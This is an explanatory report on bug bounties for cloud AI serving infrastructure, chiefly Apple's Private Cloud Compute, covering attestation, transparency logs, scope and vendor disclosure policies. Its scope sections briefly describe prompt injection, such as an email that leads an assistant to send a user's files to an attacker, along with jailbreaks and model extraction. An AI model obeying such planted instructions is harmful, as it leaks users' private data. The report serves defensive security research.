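# Bug Bounties for Cloud AI Infrastructure: Research Environments, Source Access and Scope

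## How AI requests are served and how bug bounties work

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s, and operators of cloud AI services now run them too. Some of the AI bounties cover serving infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and software that receive a user's request, run a model on it and return the answer. In an ordinary bounty, the researcher probes a live service from outside. A few AI operators also give researchers the server software, a virtual machine to run it in and part of the source code.

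Apple has documented its programme most fully. It covers Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs requests from Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, when the model on the user's phone or computer is too small to handle them. The flaws a researcher could find in PCC depend on where a user's request travels and who could read it on the way.

### From the phone to the accelerator and back

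In a conventional cloud service, the phone encrypts a request with TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses. TLS protects the request only until it reaches the operator's network. Cloudflare, whose network receives traffic for many websites, describes the usual sequence in its documentation, *HTTP requests*: the network drops obvious attack traffic, then decrypts and inspects the request. A load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines, picks a server. Inference software on that server feeds the request to the model, which runs on an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The answer travels back the same way. At several of these steps, the operator's machines hold the request in readable form.

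Apple redesigned the route so that fewer machines can read anything. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, traced the phone's end of it by taking apart Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone while the Notes app summarised a text. Together with Apple's own documentation, their work gives this sequence:

1. Software on the device decides whether the local model can do the job. In their tests proofreading stayed on the device, while summaries of texts and emails went to PCC. The decision happens in the background, and they found no setting that keeps everything local.
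2. The device already holds its credentials. Apple's identity service gives each eligible device a long-lived token, which the device exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple issues both with blind signatures, a technique that prevents the signer from recognising later what it signed. A token therefore proves that its holder may use PCC without revealing who the holder is.
3. The device obtains from a load balancer a short list of servers, or PCC nodes, that are likely to be free. It checks their certificates and software, then encrypts the request so that only those nodes can open it.
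4. The encrypted request goes to a relay that an outside company operates. The relay knows the device's network address but cannot read the request, and it passes the request on without the address. RFC Editor's *RFC 9458* specifies this arrangement, known as Oblivious HTTP.
5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and forwards the request, still encrypted, to a node.
6. The node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and sends back the answer. Its software must then delete the user's data.

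The separation in step 4 holds only while Apple and the relay's operator do not pool what they know.

The route has grown since 2024. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026), some requests now run on NVIDIA accelerators in Google's data centres. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas in July 2026, lists agents that coordinate tools across several PCC nodes, so a single request may now involve more than one node.

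Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, routes requests differently. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, describes a front-end server that receives the request and an orchestration server that chooses which of Google's own accelerators will process it. Another server filters the answer against Google's content policies before it returns to the phone. Because this server has to read the answer, it needs the same protection as the rest of the system.

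### Where the request lies open

Messaging services can use end-to-end encryption because their servers can relay messages without decrypting them, but a server that runs a model on a prompt has to process the prompt's contents. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, and for splitting a computation among several companies so that no single one holds the whole input. These methods work for simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but Anderson and colleagues estimate that modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation. They conclude that any practical service must run the model on unencrypted data, and that users have to trust whoever built the hardware.

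So the prompt is always readable in a server's memory at some point, and in a conventional service many people and programs have access to that server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post that introduced the system, describes how data can be exposed without any malice. Staff troubleshooting a load balancer may log thousands of users' requests, and an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may copy personal data. Ransomware gangs target administrators' credentials to get the same access. Courts can also order an operator to hand over data it keeps. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites a New York Times lawsuit that compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

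Designers who want to reduce this exposure first draw a trust boundary. Only servers inside the boundary may decrypt user data, and that data must never appear unencrypted outside it. In PCC, the nodes are inside the boundary, while the load balancers and gateways are outside it and hold no keys to the requests they handle.

Confidential computing is one way to enforce such a line on rented or shared machines. It uses processor features that encrypt a workload and isolate it from the machine's owner and host software, so even an administrator with full control of the host cannot read the protected memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, includes attestation in its definition of confidential computing.

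Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a server is running. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the firmware, operating system and application, then signs it with a key that it protects. A phone can check both the signature and the fingerprint before it sends anything. This check shows which program is running but not whether the program is any good, so someone also has to examine it.

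### From published rules to disclosure

A bounty starts with a document in which the operator states which systems researchers may test, which methods they may use and what evidence they must send. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies, covers most of the stages, whether or not the operator pays researchers. The agencies want the scope to be as wide as possible because arbitrary limits do not constrain real attackers. They also want researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it. They say an operator may forbid acts such as planting malware, copying or deleting data, and flooding a service until it fails. In return, the operator offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research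 that follows the rules.

A researcher who finds a flaw writes a report, ideally with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. CISA suggests that the operator reply within a set time, such as two to three business days. Staff then triage the report, checking whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, treats validation and prioritisation as separate jobs, because an accurate report may still have to wait behind a more serious one. Engineers then develop a fix. It is good practice for them to let the researcher test it, and to look for other flaws of the same class while they are working on the code.

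Operators differ on when they pay and how they set the amount. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the October 2024 post that opened the PCC bounty, Apple said it would judge each report by its quality, its proof of what an attacker could exploit, and the effect on users. Maximum awards at the time ranged from $50,000 for data leaks caused by a deployment or configuration mistake to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any privileges.

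The last stage is disclosure. The operator publishes an advisory, often with a CVE identifier (a catalogue number for a publicly known vulnerability), and may credit the finder. CISA and its partners warn against long embargoes because attackers may discover the same flaw independently. In CERT/CC's sequence, the public hears of a flaw before customers install the fix, because customers need to know that there is a fix to install. A cloud operator, however, can repair its own servers first and publish afterwards, or not publish at all. Users get faster repairs, but outsiders have less chance of learning that a flaw existed.

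Bug bounties differ from vulnerability disclosure policies and penetration tests. A vulnerability disclosure policy gives outsiders a way to report flaws and usually a safe harbour, but no fee. When CISA prepared an order for US federal agencies to adopt such policies, it explained that the order did not establish a federal bug bounty, as quoted in Security Magazine. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020) also distinguishes bug bounties from penetration tests, in which an organisation privately hires researchers to find ways to attack its systems. Unlike bounty hunters, hired testers are paid even if they find nothing.

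The Google review is an example of hired work, though it relied more on reading designs and code than on attacking the system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it during 2025, with access to Google's documentation and a dedicated chat channel. Among other things, they found that timing patterns in the relay might identify a user under particular conditions, and rated the exploitability low. The contract excluded the phone apps and the confidential computing platform beneath Google's servers. A bounty has no fixed team or end date, but its participants have no obligation to examine the less interesting parts of a system.

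An audit has a narrower purpose. The auditor tests whether a company's controls worked as described over a stated period, while a bounty hunter is paid for showing a way around them. Apple's SOC 3 report on PCC provisioning (2026) covers the controls for issuing certificates to new nodes, which the auditor found effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The auditor's opinion does not cover Apple's wider cybersecurity risk management, the performance or integrity of its AI services, or physical security at the outside companies that host some of the machines.

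### What AI companies pay for

AI companies offer rewards for finding three kinds of problem, and they often use the phrase "bug bounty" for all three. The first is a flaw in infrastructure, such as a way to read another customer's prompt from a server. The second is abuse of an AI product, such as when an attacker hides instructions in an email and an assistant that processes the email forwards private files. The third is a failure of model behaviour, where a prompt gets the model to produce text that its developer meant it to refuse. This report is about infrastructure bounties.

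*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that many researchers did not know which channel to use for which problem. OpenAI takes vulnerabilities through a form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd and safety incidents through a separate form for reporting content. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme and directs content violations elsewhere. The survey uses "flaw" for everything from security holes to harmful behaviour, and a report can describe a valid flaw and still be outside the scope of the programme that receives it.

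The PCC study examined both Apple's infrastructure and the model running on it. Dittmar and colleagues studied how Apple's servers handle access tokens. They also gave the model identical résumés under different names and forced it to choose; it always picked the first candidate on the list. This behavior comes from the model, so better server security or different encryption would not change it.

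### Why probing a live service reveals little

In its June 2024 post, Apple justified its unusual programme by naming three difficulties with conventional cloud AI. First, privacy promises are hard to verify and enforce. If an operator promises not to log certain data, researchers generally cannot check, and a later version of the software may start logging it by accident. Second, the running software is opaque. Operators rarely describe it in detail, and even if they used only open-source programs, a phone would have no widely deployed way to confirm that the server runs the unmodified version, or to notice when it changes. Third, limits on administrators are hard to enforce while those administrators are using emergency access. The independent security firm Trail of Bits agreed in its commentary *PCC* (2024) that the traditional model was not a viable starting point, and judged Apple's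 design far better than many others.

Outside testing is not useless, and the token experiments are the best evidence of what it can do. Dittmar and colleagues altered the tokens stored on their own machines and watched how PCC responded:

- They swapped in tokens from a different Mac, and requests still succeeded, although Apple's documentation describes a check that each one-time token derives from the device's long-lived token.
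- They used the same "one-time" token between two and five times before it stopped working.
- They overwrote the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, and the servers accepted it. Apple's published source code contains a check for that signature, so they inferred that Apple had not switched it on.

None of these differences between documentation and live behaviour let an attacker in without a valid one-time token, but nobody could have found them by reading the documents alone. Two of the three count as discrepancies only because Apple had published something to compare the servers with. If the service had no public code or specification, the same tests would have shown a server accepting some odd tokens, and testers could not have told whether this was a mistake or a design choice.

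The study could not establish whether PCC's servers delete users' requests. The researchers found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests, and took this as confirmation of what the privacy design predicts. This is weak evidence of deletion, because a server could store every prompt for years without letting any of them influence a reply. As the researchers point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete a request; deletion depends on what the node's software does, which cannot be observed from a phone.

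Changes over time raise the same problem. Apple announced a new model in January 2026, while the researchers were still taking measurements. To check whether PCC had switched to it, they repeated selected requests and found that the answers had stayed the same. This method can detect a different model, but it would miss a new line of logging code. Request limits were another obstacle. One long-lived token supported roughly 1,000 requests a day, and a second limit sometimes disabled a token for one to two months after as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day.

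The most serious flaw in an AI service is one that exposes other users' prompts, and the direct way to prove it on a live system is to expose them. Rules of the kind that CISA recommends forbid copying data and require researchers to stop once they have confirmed the flaw, so a careful researcher may have to stop before learning how far it reaches. Researchers can avoid this conflict by running a copy of the server software on their own computers, where the only prompts are their own. They can also inspect the copy's code. But their findings are evidence about the real service only if the copy matches what the operator runs. Apple made that match one of PCC's five core requirements, which it calls verifiable transparency.

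## Setting the scope: what counts as a break

A researcher with a copy of the server software still needs to know which findings the operator will accept as a break. To define this, the operator can name the asset it wants to protect, draw the trust boundary around the machines that may handle that asset, list the attackers it expects, and state which outcomes those attackers must not be able to achieve. The bounty pays for those outcomes.

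In PCC the asset is the user's request and any personal data attached to it, and the boundary encloses the PCC nodes. The attackers in Apple's June 2024 post include Apple's own administrators, criminals who have stolen an administrator's credentials, someone who tampers with a server before it reaches the data centre, and an intruder who controls both a node and the load balancer. Apple assumes that the most capable of them could defeat some hardware protections and read whatever a node is processing at that moment. It tries to make large-scale hardware attacks expensive and conspicuous, and to prevent a small-scale attacker from choosing whose data to read, but it does not promise to stop the most capable attacker at every node.

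### Five requirements and three threat classes

Apple sets out what attackers must not achieve in five requirements, and it kept all five when it extended PCC to Google's data centres in June 2026.

- Stateless computation: PCC uses personal data only to answer the request. Nobody but the user may see the data, not even Apple staff during processing, and PCC keeps none of it afterwards, including in logs.
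- Enforceable guarantees: technical mechanisms uphold the privacy promises, without relying on outside components such as a load balancer that decrypts traffic.
- No privileged runtime access: nodes have no interface through which staff could bypass the protections, even during an outage, and nobody can add one to a running node.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one particular user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system, which Apple is more likely to detect.
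- Verifiable transparency: researchers can check the promises and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in production.

In October 2024 Apple based its PCC bounty on three classes of threat. Accidental data disclosure covers configuration flaws and design problems that expose data. External compromise from user requests covers outsiders who get into PCC by sending it a malicious request. Physical or internal access covers attackers who compromise the system through its internal interfaces.

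The list of rewards is narrower than either set. As of October 2026, Apple's bounty categories page lists rewards for remote attacks, attacks from a privileged network position, and accidental disclosures. To earn a reward for either kind of attack, a researcher has to reach a user's request data, or sensitive information about it, outside the trust boundary, or run code that Apple has not signed or attested. The table matches each requirement with a finding that would violate it and with the closest entry on that page.

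| Requirement | A finding that would violate it | Closest published category |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A node copies part of a prompt into a log, or keeps it after answering | Accidental disclosure if the data gets out; none if it stays on the node |
| Enforceable guarantees | Someone who controls a load balancer can read requests | Request data from a privileged network position |
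| No privileged runtime access | A management tool lets staff load a new program onto a running node | Unattested code |
| Non-targetability | An attacker sends a chosen user's requests to a chosen node | None |
| Verifiable transparency | A node runs code that is missing from its attestation | Unattested code |

The bounty lists no reward for steering a user's requests, although preventing this is one of Apple's five requirements. One named threat class includes attackers who physically open a server, but the corresponding reward mentions only a privileged network position.

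Apple covers such gaps with a general clause. In 2024 it promised to consider any issue with a significant impact on PCC, even outside the published categories. In its current bounty guidelines, Apple makes a similar offer for any exploitable issue that affects users' security and could threaten them in the real world. A researcher who can steer requests may therefore submit the finding, but cannot know beforehand whether Apple will pay or how much. A longer list of categories would give more certainty, but no list can cover every flaw, so an operator needs a general clause anyway.

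### Other assets a bounty could protect

Isolation between customers is valuable on an AI server in addition to user data, and the two are closely related because the usual way to prove a failure of isolation is to read another customer's data. PCC handles the first stage of each request in a separate address space, and it periodically replaces the address spaces that hold user data, which limits what a later request could find there. Isolating customers has become harder as the service has grown. The security guide's 2026 contents page, as recorded by ConductAtlas, lists an agent for longer conversations that carries a limited amount of information from one request to the next. If that information reached the wrong conversation, one user could receive another's data without anyone breaking into a node. Apple's entry for request data outside the trust boundary appears to cover this.

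An attacker can corrupt an answer without reading anything private. A tampered model could leave a warning out of a summary or recommend a fraudulent website. Apple protects model files on its nodes with the same mechanism that guards the operating system against alteration, but its categories page has no entry for altered answers. An attacker who ran unapproved code to alter them would qualify under the code entry, so the gap is limited to attacks that leave the code unchanged. According to the guide's contents page, nodes accept some configuration settings and downloaded assets while in service. A flaw in that channel might change answers without changing any attested program.

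Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, belong to the operator or its supplier and may have cost a lot to produce. *Confidential Inference Paper*, a document on Anthropic's website, treats model confidentiality and data confidentiality as separate aims and sketches a system that serves both. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues for combining them and explains that an operator can encrypt the weights so that only the protected servers can decrypt them.

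PCC's published categories would catch a weight thief only by accident, for instance if the thief ran unattested code on a node. A programme meant to stop weight theft would have to start with a different set of attackers. PCC is designed to keep user data from its operator, whereas the operator is the victim when someone steals weights. The suspects are employees with access to model storage, the owner of any rented machines, and customers who can query the model. The boundary would also have to take in places that no prompt ever reaches, such as the storage that holds the weights and the service that releases the decryption key. The programme could then list outcomes such as these:

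- reading usable weights from a server's disk or an accelerator's memory
- persuading the key service to release a key to a server with unapproved software
- moving a file as large as the model out of the boundary without setting off an alarm
- reconstructing a useful part of the model from its answers to many queries

Researchers would not need to touch the real weights to prove most of these breaks. The operator could replace the weights with a worthless file of the same size.

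### Hard cases

PCC has no general-purpose logging. Its nodes may emit only log fields that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance, and a program called splunkloggingd filters them on the way out. If a mistaken setting let fragments of prompts through the filter, the finding would fit the accidental disclosure category. It is less clear whether that category covers a case where the filter works as designed but reviewers approved a bad field, such as one that records an error message containing the user's text. Apple's threat class includes "system design issues", but the reward entry mentions only deployment and configuration. It is also unclear whether a field that revealed the length or subject of a request would count, because Apple does not define "sensitive information about the user's requests".

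A flaw in a shared open-source library may be another developer's responsibility. Apple's guidelines exclude reports about third-party hardware, software and services, and direct researchers to the developer. In its June 2026 post, however, Apple counts every component, from firmware to application code, as part of PCC's trusted computing base, the parts its security depends on. These positions are compatible if Apple judges reports by what the attack achieves. A bug in an image decoder would then go to the decoder's maintainers, but a malicious photo that used the bug to take over a PCC node would count as an attack on PCC. The rules are not explicit about this. They are also unclear about flaws in Google's host software, since the top reward requires code execution "within the Apple PCC software image". Apple promised details of the research programme for the Google servers later in 2026.

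Non-targetability is meant to prevent an attacker from steering one user's requests to a chosen server. Apple calls its defence target diffusion. The load balancer cannot identify the user behind a request, so it cannot choose nodes for a particular user, and one compromised node can decrypt only a small share of all traffic. To steer requests by network address, an attacker would have to control both the third-party relay and Apple's load balancer. A researcher might bypass one of these defences without being able to read any requests. No published bounty category sets a reward for such a bypass, although it would be half of a serious attack.

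Dittmar and colleagues reported one such partial finding. Each one-time token contains a number that the device computes from its long-lived token and an extra value called a salt. Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can repeat the calculation, learn that the tokens belong together, and group the requests from that device. Only the node that processes a request receives all three, which limits the danger, and the long-lived token does not identify its owner. Whether this breaks non-targetability depends on the definition. In their June 2026 conference talk, Dittmar and colleagues took the promise to mean that nobody can link a request to the user or to other requests, while Apple's requirement is about attackers who single out a user's data. Apple acknowledged their reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or its checks.

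Denial of service threatens none of PCC's five requirements, and the categories page does not list it. CISA recognises in its guidance that operators have good reason to forbid floods of traffic against a live service. A single request that crashes a node is more interesting, because a crash can be the first sign of a memory error that an attacker could develop into code execution. Crashing healthy nodes might also help an attacker who already controls one node, because more requests would go to it, though the attacker still could not choose whose. Other abuse of capacity harms only the operator. Dittmar and colleagues could fetch six long-lived tokens in a row from one device before reaching Apple's limit, and they sent more than 40,000 requests in all. This exposed nobody's data, so it would be hard to present as a threat to users.

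Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, can cause two kinds of leak. In the first, the attacker's text makes a server return data from a stranger's request. This is an isolation failure, even though the attacker caused it with English sentences. In the second, the victim's own assistant reads a malicious email and sends the victim's files to the attacker through a tool it is allowed to use. Every server may be working as designed, but the data has left the trust boundary. A researcher could therefore argue that Apple's request-data entry applies, while Apple could reply that the fault lies in the app or the model. In a 2026 developer session, Apple described language models as powerful components that risk "being tricked". Apple's programming tool Xcode limits what its agent can do, for example with a list of approved common tools and requests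 for the user's permission. If an attack got past such a limit, the researcher would have a specific broken control to report.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. In the simplest case, it affects only the person who typed it, crosses no trust boundary, and matches none of PCC's categories.

### How AI vendors draw the line

Few AI vendors mention jailbreaks in their disclosure policies, and most of those that do exclude them, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The three University of Edinburgh researchers took 264 companies from nine AI product categories compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, bounty platforms and search engines, and collected 168 documents. Forty-eight vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers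 divided the relevant text from those policies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To test the labels, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. One researcher then coded the rest.

Ninety-six vendors (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws. About 40% paid bounties, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the remainder offered little more than a contact address. Piao and colleagues also classed 46 vendors as proactive about AI reports, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Most of the restrictive vendors had no reporting channel, and only seven vendors explicitly refused AI reports. Apple is among the 29 proactive vendors that add AI products or flaws to their existing rules with little further guidance.

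The policies agree on breaches of ordinary security and diverge on what models say. These are the numbers of times that policies placed some of the main types in or out of scope:

| Type of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
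| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small and cover policies up to August 2025, so the pattern matters more than the exact proportions. Model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, stands out because it harms the vendor rather than the user. Google explained that models often contain sensitive intellectual property, including their weights. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

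Vendors gave several reasons for excluding model behaviour. Eight wanted evidence of a security impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that researchers could not reproduce the results reliably, a real difficulty when a system may answer the same prompt differently each time. Four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch such problems directly. Google excluded jailbreaks, saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible.

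The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session suits an infrastructure bounty well, since a user who persuades a model to drop a refusal gains no access to anyone else's data. The argument fails once a model can act on other people's accounts. One policy in the sample addresses this by accepting a flaw only when the model's output changes "the state of a victim's account or data". That rule would still exclude an assistant that reveals private files to the wrong person, so an infrastructure bounty would also need to cover disclosure.

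The argument for excluding flaws because they can't be fixed is weaker, since a flaw can hurt people whether or not an engineer can patch it. Piao and colleagues take this argument as an admission that vendors are shipping products they know they can never fix, or at least not directly. The argument does support a different way of paying, because a vendor that rewarded each report separately could end up paying for endless variations on one weakness. Eight vendors send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing, while Anthropic has expanded its bounty to cover the safeguards around its models.

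Another objection is that scopes neglect the failures the public sees most. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents involving vendors in the study, yet only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The comparison probably overstates the mismatch, because the incident database relies heavily on press coverage and a data leak that a company quietly repairs may never appear in it. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated reporting systems and share the data with outside researchers, but they do not ask vendors to pay for reports of these problems.

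Some vendors may see no need for special AI rules because they think a leak of user data deserves payment whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt. The study offers some support for this view. When policies described AI flaws by the security property at stake, such as data access or system integrity, they accepted them in 29 of 32 mentions. But if a policy does not mention AI, researchers can misjudge what the vendor will act on. The policy of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, did not mention AI vulnerabilities, yet the company patched a prompt injection that let attackers run arbitrary code through its agent.

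## Publishing the software: images, transparency log and partial source code

Apple's bounty covers attacks that run unattested code on a PCC node, so Apple and researchers need an agreed record of which code is attested. The record also lets researchers connect a flaw in a downloaded copy of the software to the live servers. In June 2024, Apple described how the record works.

### From a build to a phone's decision

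The connection has five steps:

1. Apple builds a release and measures it. A measurement is a hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. Changing one byte of the file changes the number completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number.
2. Apple enters the measurement in its transparency log, a public record that it can extend but cannot alter unnoticed.
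3. Apple publishes the software image, the set of files from which a node starts. The image includes the operating system, the applications and all other relevant executables. A researcher can measure the download and compare the result with the log.
4. A node attests to the measurements of the software it has loaded. PCC nodes run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that particular node, and nobody can extend the list while the node is running. The attestation should therefore cover all the node's code.
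5. The user's device looks for the attested measurements in the log. If it finds them, it encrypts the request's key for that node. If not, the node gets nothing it can decrypt.

| Step | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Two different builds sharing one identity | Whether the measurement covers everything that runs |
| Log entry | Apple quietly deleting or rewriting a release | Whether the release is safe |
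| Published image | Apple handing researchers a cleaned-up copy | What the code does before Apple publishes it |
| Attestation | A node running other software under the release's name | Forged hardware keys, and attacks on a node after it has started |
| Device's check | User data reaching a node with an unlisted build | What happens on servers outside the trust boundary |

Suppose a researcher finds that one release copies part of each prompt into a crash report. If the image's measurement is in the log, Apple approved that exact build, and phones would trust a node that runs it. The log does not show whether any nodes run it, or how many. Some of that information is available on the user's own device. Dittmar and colleagues note that ordinary users can check the status of the cloud software on their devices, and Apple's security guide has an appendix on the transparency data that devices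 keep.

According to the guide's July 2026 contents page, as captured by ConductAtlas, PCC nodes validate other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device, which no longer checks every server itself. When a request involves several nodes, the code that performs this check on a node is therefore as important as the code on the device.

Measurement is easy to get wrong. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, describes Trail of Bits' audit of a comparable system at WhatsApp. The auditors rated eight findings as high severity, and the post says each allowed a server to pass attestation with incomplete measurement. In such a case, the signatures are valid and the log entries are correct, but the server runs something that nobody has measured. The post treats this as a warning about Apple's servers in Google's data centres, which use similar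 hardware. The similarity is a good reason to test Apple's servers for the same mistakes, but not evidence that Apple made them.

Attestation also cannot detect attacks that happen after startup. According to the computing magazine ACM Queue, the hardware authenticates the initial configuration of a protected environment. If an attacker later exploits a bug in that code, the initial measurement does not change. Researchers can look for such bugs in the published image.

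### The 90-day limit and the readable firmware

Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever comes first. An image may therefore process users' requests for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it. During that time phones still require a logged measurement, so Apple cannot run the image and later deny having approved it. An operator who added a harmful change would leave a permanent record of the image's hash and would later have to publish the image or explain why it was missing.

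Apple calls its publication promise an enforceable guarantee because devices will not send data to nodes whose software is not publicly listed. This enforces the listing in the log, but a phone cannot check whether the image is available to download. The 90-day deadline for publishing images therefore depends on Apple keeping its word and on researchers noticing if an image is missing.

The wording about software updates suggests a reason for the delay. PCC's operating system is a reduced and hardened version of iOS, so a server image containing a fix could show attackers where to look for the same flaw on unpatched phones. The delay also means that bounty hunters may spend weeks on a flaw that Apple has already fixed on its servers.

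Apple includes two pieces of firmware in the image unencrypted, which it had never done for any of its platforms. One is sepOS, the operating system of the Secure Enclave, the part of an Apple chip that guards cryptographic keys. The other is iBoot, the bootloader, which starts the main operating system. If they were encrypted, researchers could still measure the files and match them to the log, but they could not tell what the firmware did. PCC's promises depend heavily on this firmware. The Secure Enclave protects the keys that decrypt requests, and it discards the data volume's encryption keys at every restart, so that nobody can read what a node wrote to disk before the restart.

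### How the log resists rewriting

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the operator alters an old entry, its hash and every later hash change, so anyone who saved the latest hash will notice. But a researcher checking a long chain has to work through every entry since their last visit.

A Merkle tree makes the check shorter. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, remains. The IETF, which writes internet standards, describes such a tree in its draft protocol for key transparency. The operator adds new entries at the right-hand edge. The tree supports inclusion proofs, which show that an entry is in the log, and consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the log extends an older one.

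A toy example shows how a consistency proof works. Real logs use cryptographic hash functions, but this example hashes a pair of numbers by adding seven times the left number to three times the right and keeping only the last three digits.

- Four releases have the measurements 12, 47, 33 and 80. The pair 12 and 47 gives 225, and the pair 33 and 80 gives 471.
- Combining 225 and 471 gives 2,988, so the root is 988. A researcher writes it down.
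- The operator adds releases 19 and 54, which combine to 295. Combining 988 and 295 gives 7,801, so the new root is 801.
- The researcher comes back. The log service sends the new root, 801, and one helper value, 295. The researcher combines the saved 988 with 295, gets 801, and concludes that the first four entries have not changed.

Now suppose the operator secretly replaces 47 with 48. The first pair becomes 228, the root of the first four entries becomes 9, and the root of all six becomes 948. The researcher still has 988, combines it with 295, gets 801 instead of 948, and knows someone has rewritten the history. With this toy rule, the operator could cheat by sending 344 as the helper value, because 988 and 344 also give 948. A cryptographic hash function makes such a substitute impractical to find.

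The same tree provides the inclusion proof. To prove that 33 is among the six releases, the service sends three helper values: 80, 225 and 295. The researcher combines 33 with 80 to get 471, then 225 with 471 to get 988, then 988 with 295 to get 801. A log with a million entries would need only about 20 helper values.

Apple compares its log with the log-backed map in iMessage Contact Key Verification, a feature that lets people check that they are messaging the right person. A log-backed map is a table of current values, such as each user's keys, with an append-only log of every change to the table. Such designs use Merkle trees, so the toy example is closer to Apple's log than a simple hash chain is. Apple's research tools can list the releases and verify the log's consistency. The guide also documents the protocol for querying the log, so a researcher could write an independent checker.

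A consistency proof does not stop an operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show researchers one tree and a targeted phone another, and each tree would pass every check on its own. Apple's rules for a different kind of log, the public logs of website certificates, forbid operators from showing conflicting views of the tree to different parties. The usual defence is for independent observers to compare the roots they have received. For PCC, a user could compare the releases recorded on a phone with those in the public log, though few people are likely to do so.

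### The source code that Apple releases

An image contains compiled programs, which are written for processors and are slow for people to read. To speed up the work, Apple also publishes part of the source code. In October 2024 it named four projects:

- CloudAttestation builds a node's attestations and validates them.
- Thimble includes privatecloudcomputed, the background program on a user's device that uses CloudAttestation to reject nodes with unlisted software.
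- splunkloggingd is the filter for logs that leave a node.
- srd_tools contains the tools for running PCC software on a Mac, so researchers can see how that environment differs from a real node.

9to5Mac's *Security Bite*, a column published soon after the release, also lists AppleComputeEnsembler, CloudBoard, CloudMetrics, CloudRemoteDiagnostics, SecurityMonitorLite and darwinOSBits among the repository's contents. PCC nodes use CloudBoard to handle requests, and it contains the code that checks access tokens. Some of the column's descriptions were guesses, including its incorrect suggestion that CloudBoard handles clipboard operations between devices. CloudRemoteDiagnostics is a natural place to test Apple's promise that its staff have no privileged access, since a diagnostic tool that could read too much would break that promise.

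PCC has grown considerably since then. The guide's 2026 contents page lists image generation, speech synthesis and analysis of home security video, but describes the source code only as covering "certain security-critical PCC components". Apple has promised to publish every production image, but only periodic releases of selected source code. A 2025 catalogue record dates the creation of Apple's repository to 24 October 2024 and the latest upload to 11 April 2025. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the source code is as recent as the image they have downloaded.

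Apple describes the licence as a limited-use agreement that allows deeper analysis, and the repository's introduction restricts the code to security research and verification. The programmer Saagar Jha, quoted on Michael Tsai's blog (2024), noted that the licence is not open source and limits use to 90 days. Jha also doubted that these terms fit well with the rules of GitHub, which hosts the code and requires that others can view and copy public code. The 90-day limit on use is separate from the 90 days that Apple allows itself for publishing images. It could make a long investigation difficult. Dittmar and colleagues' benchmark runs alone lasted from December 2025 to early March 2026.

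### Matching source to a running server

Nobody outside Apple can compile the published source and get the shipped software. Much of the source is missing. Dittmar and colleagues also report that the builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot repeat them and get identical files, and that the compiled binaries lack symbols, the names programmers gave to functions and variables. Researchers have to match the source to the shipped software piece by piece, by finding a check in the source, locating it in the binary and then testing what it does at run time.

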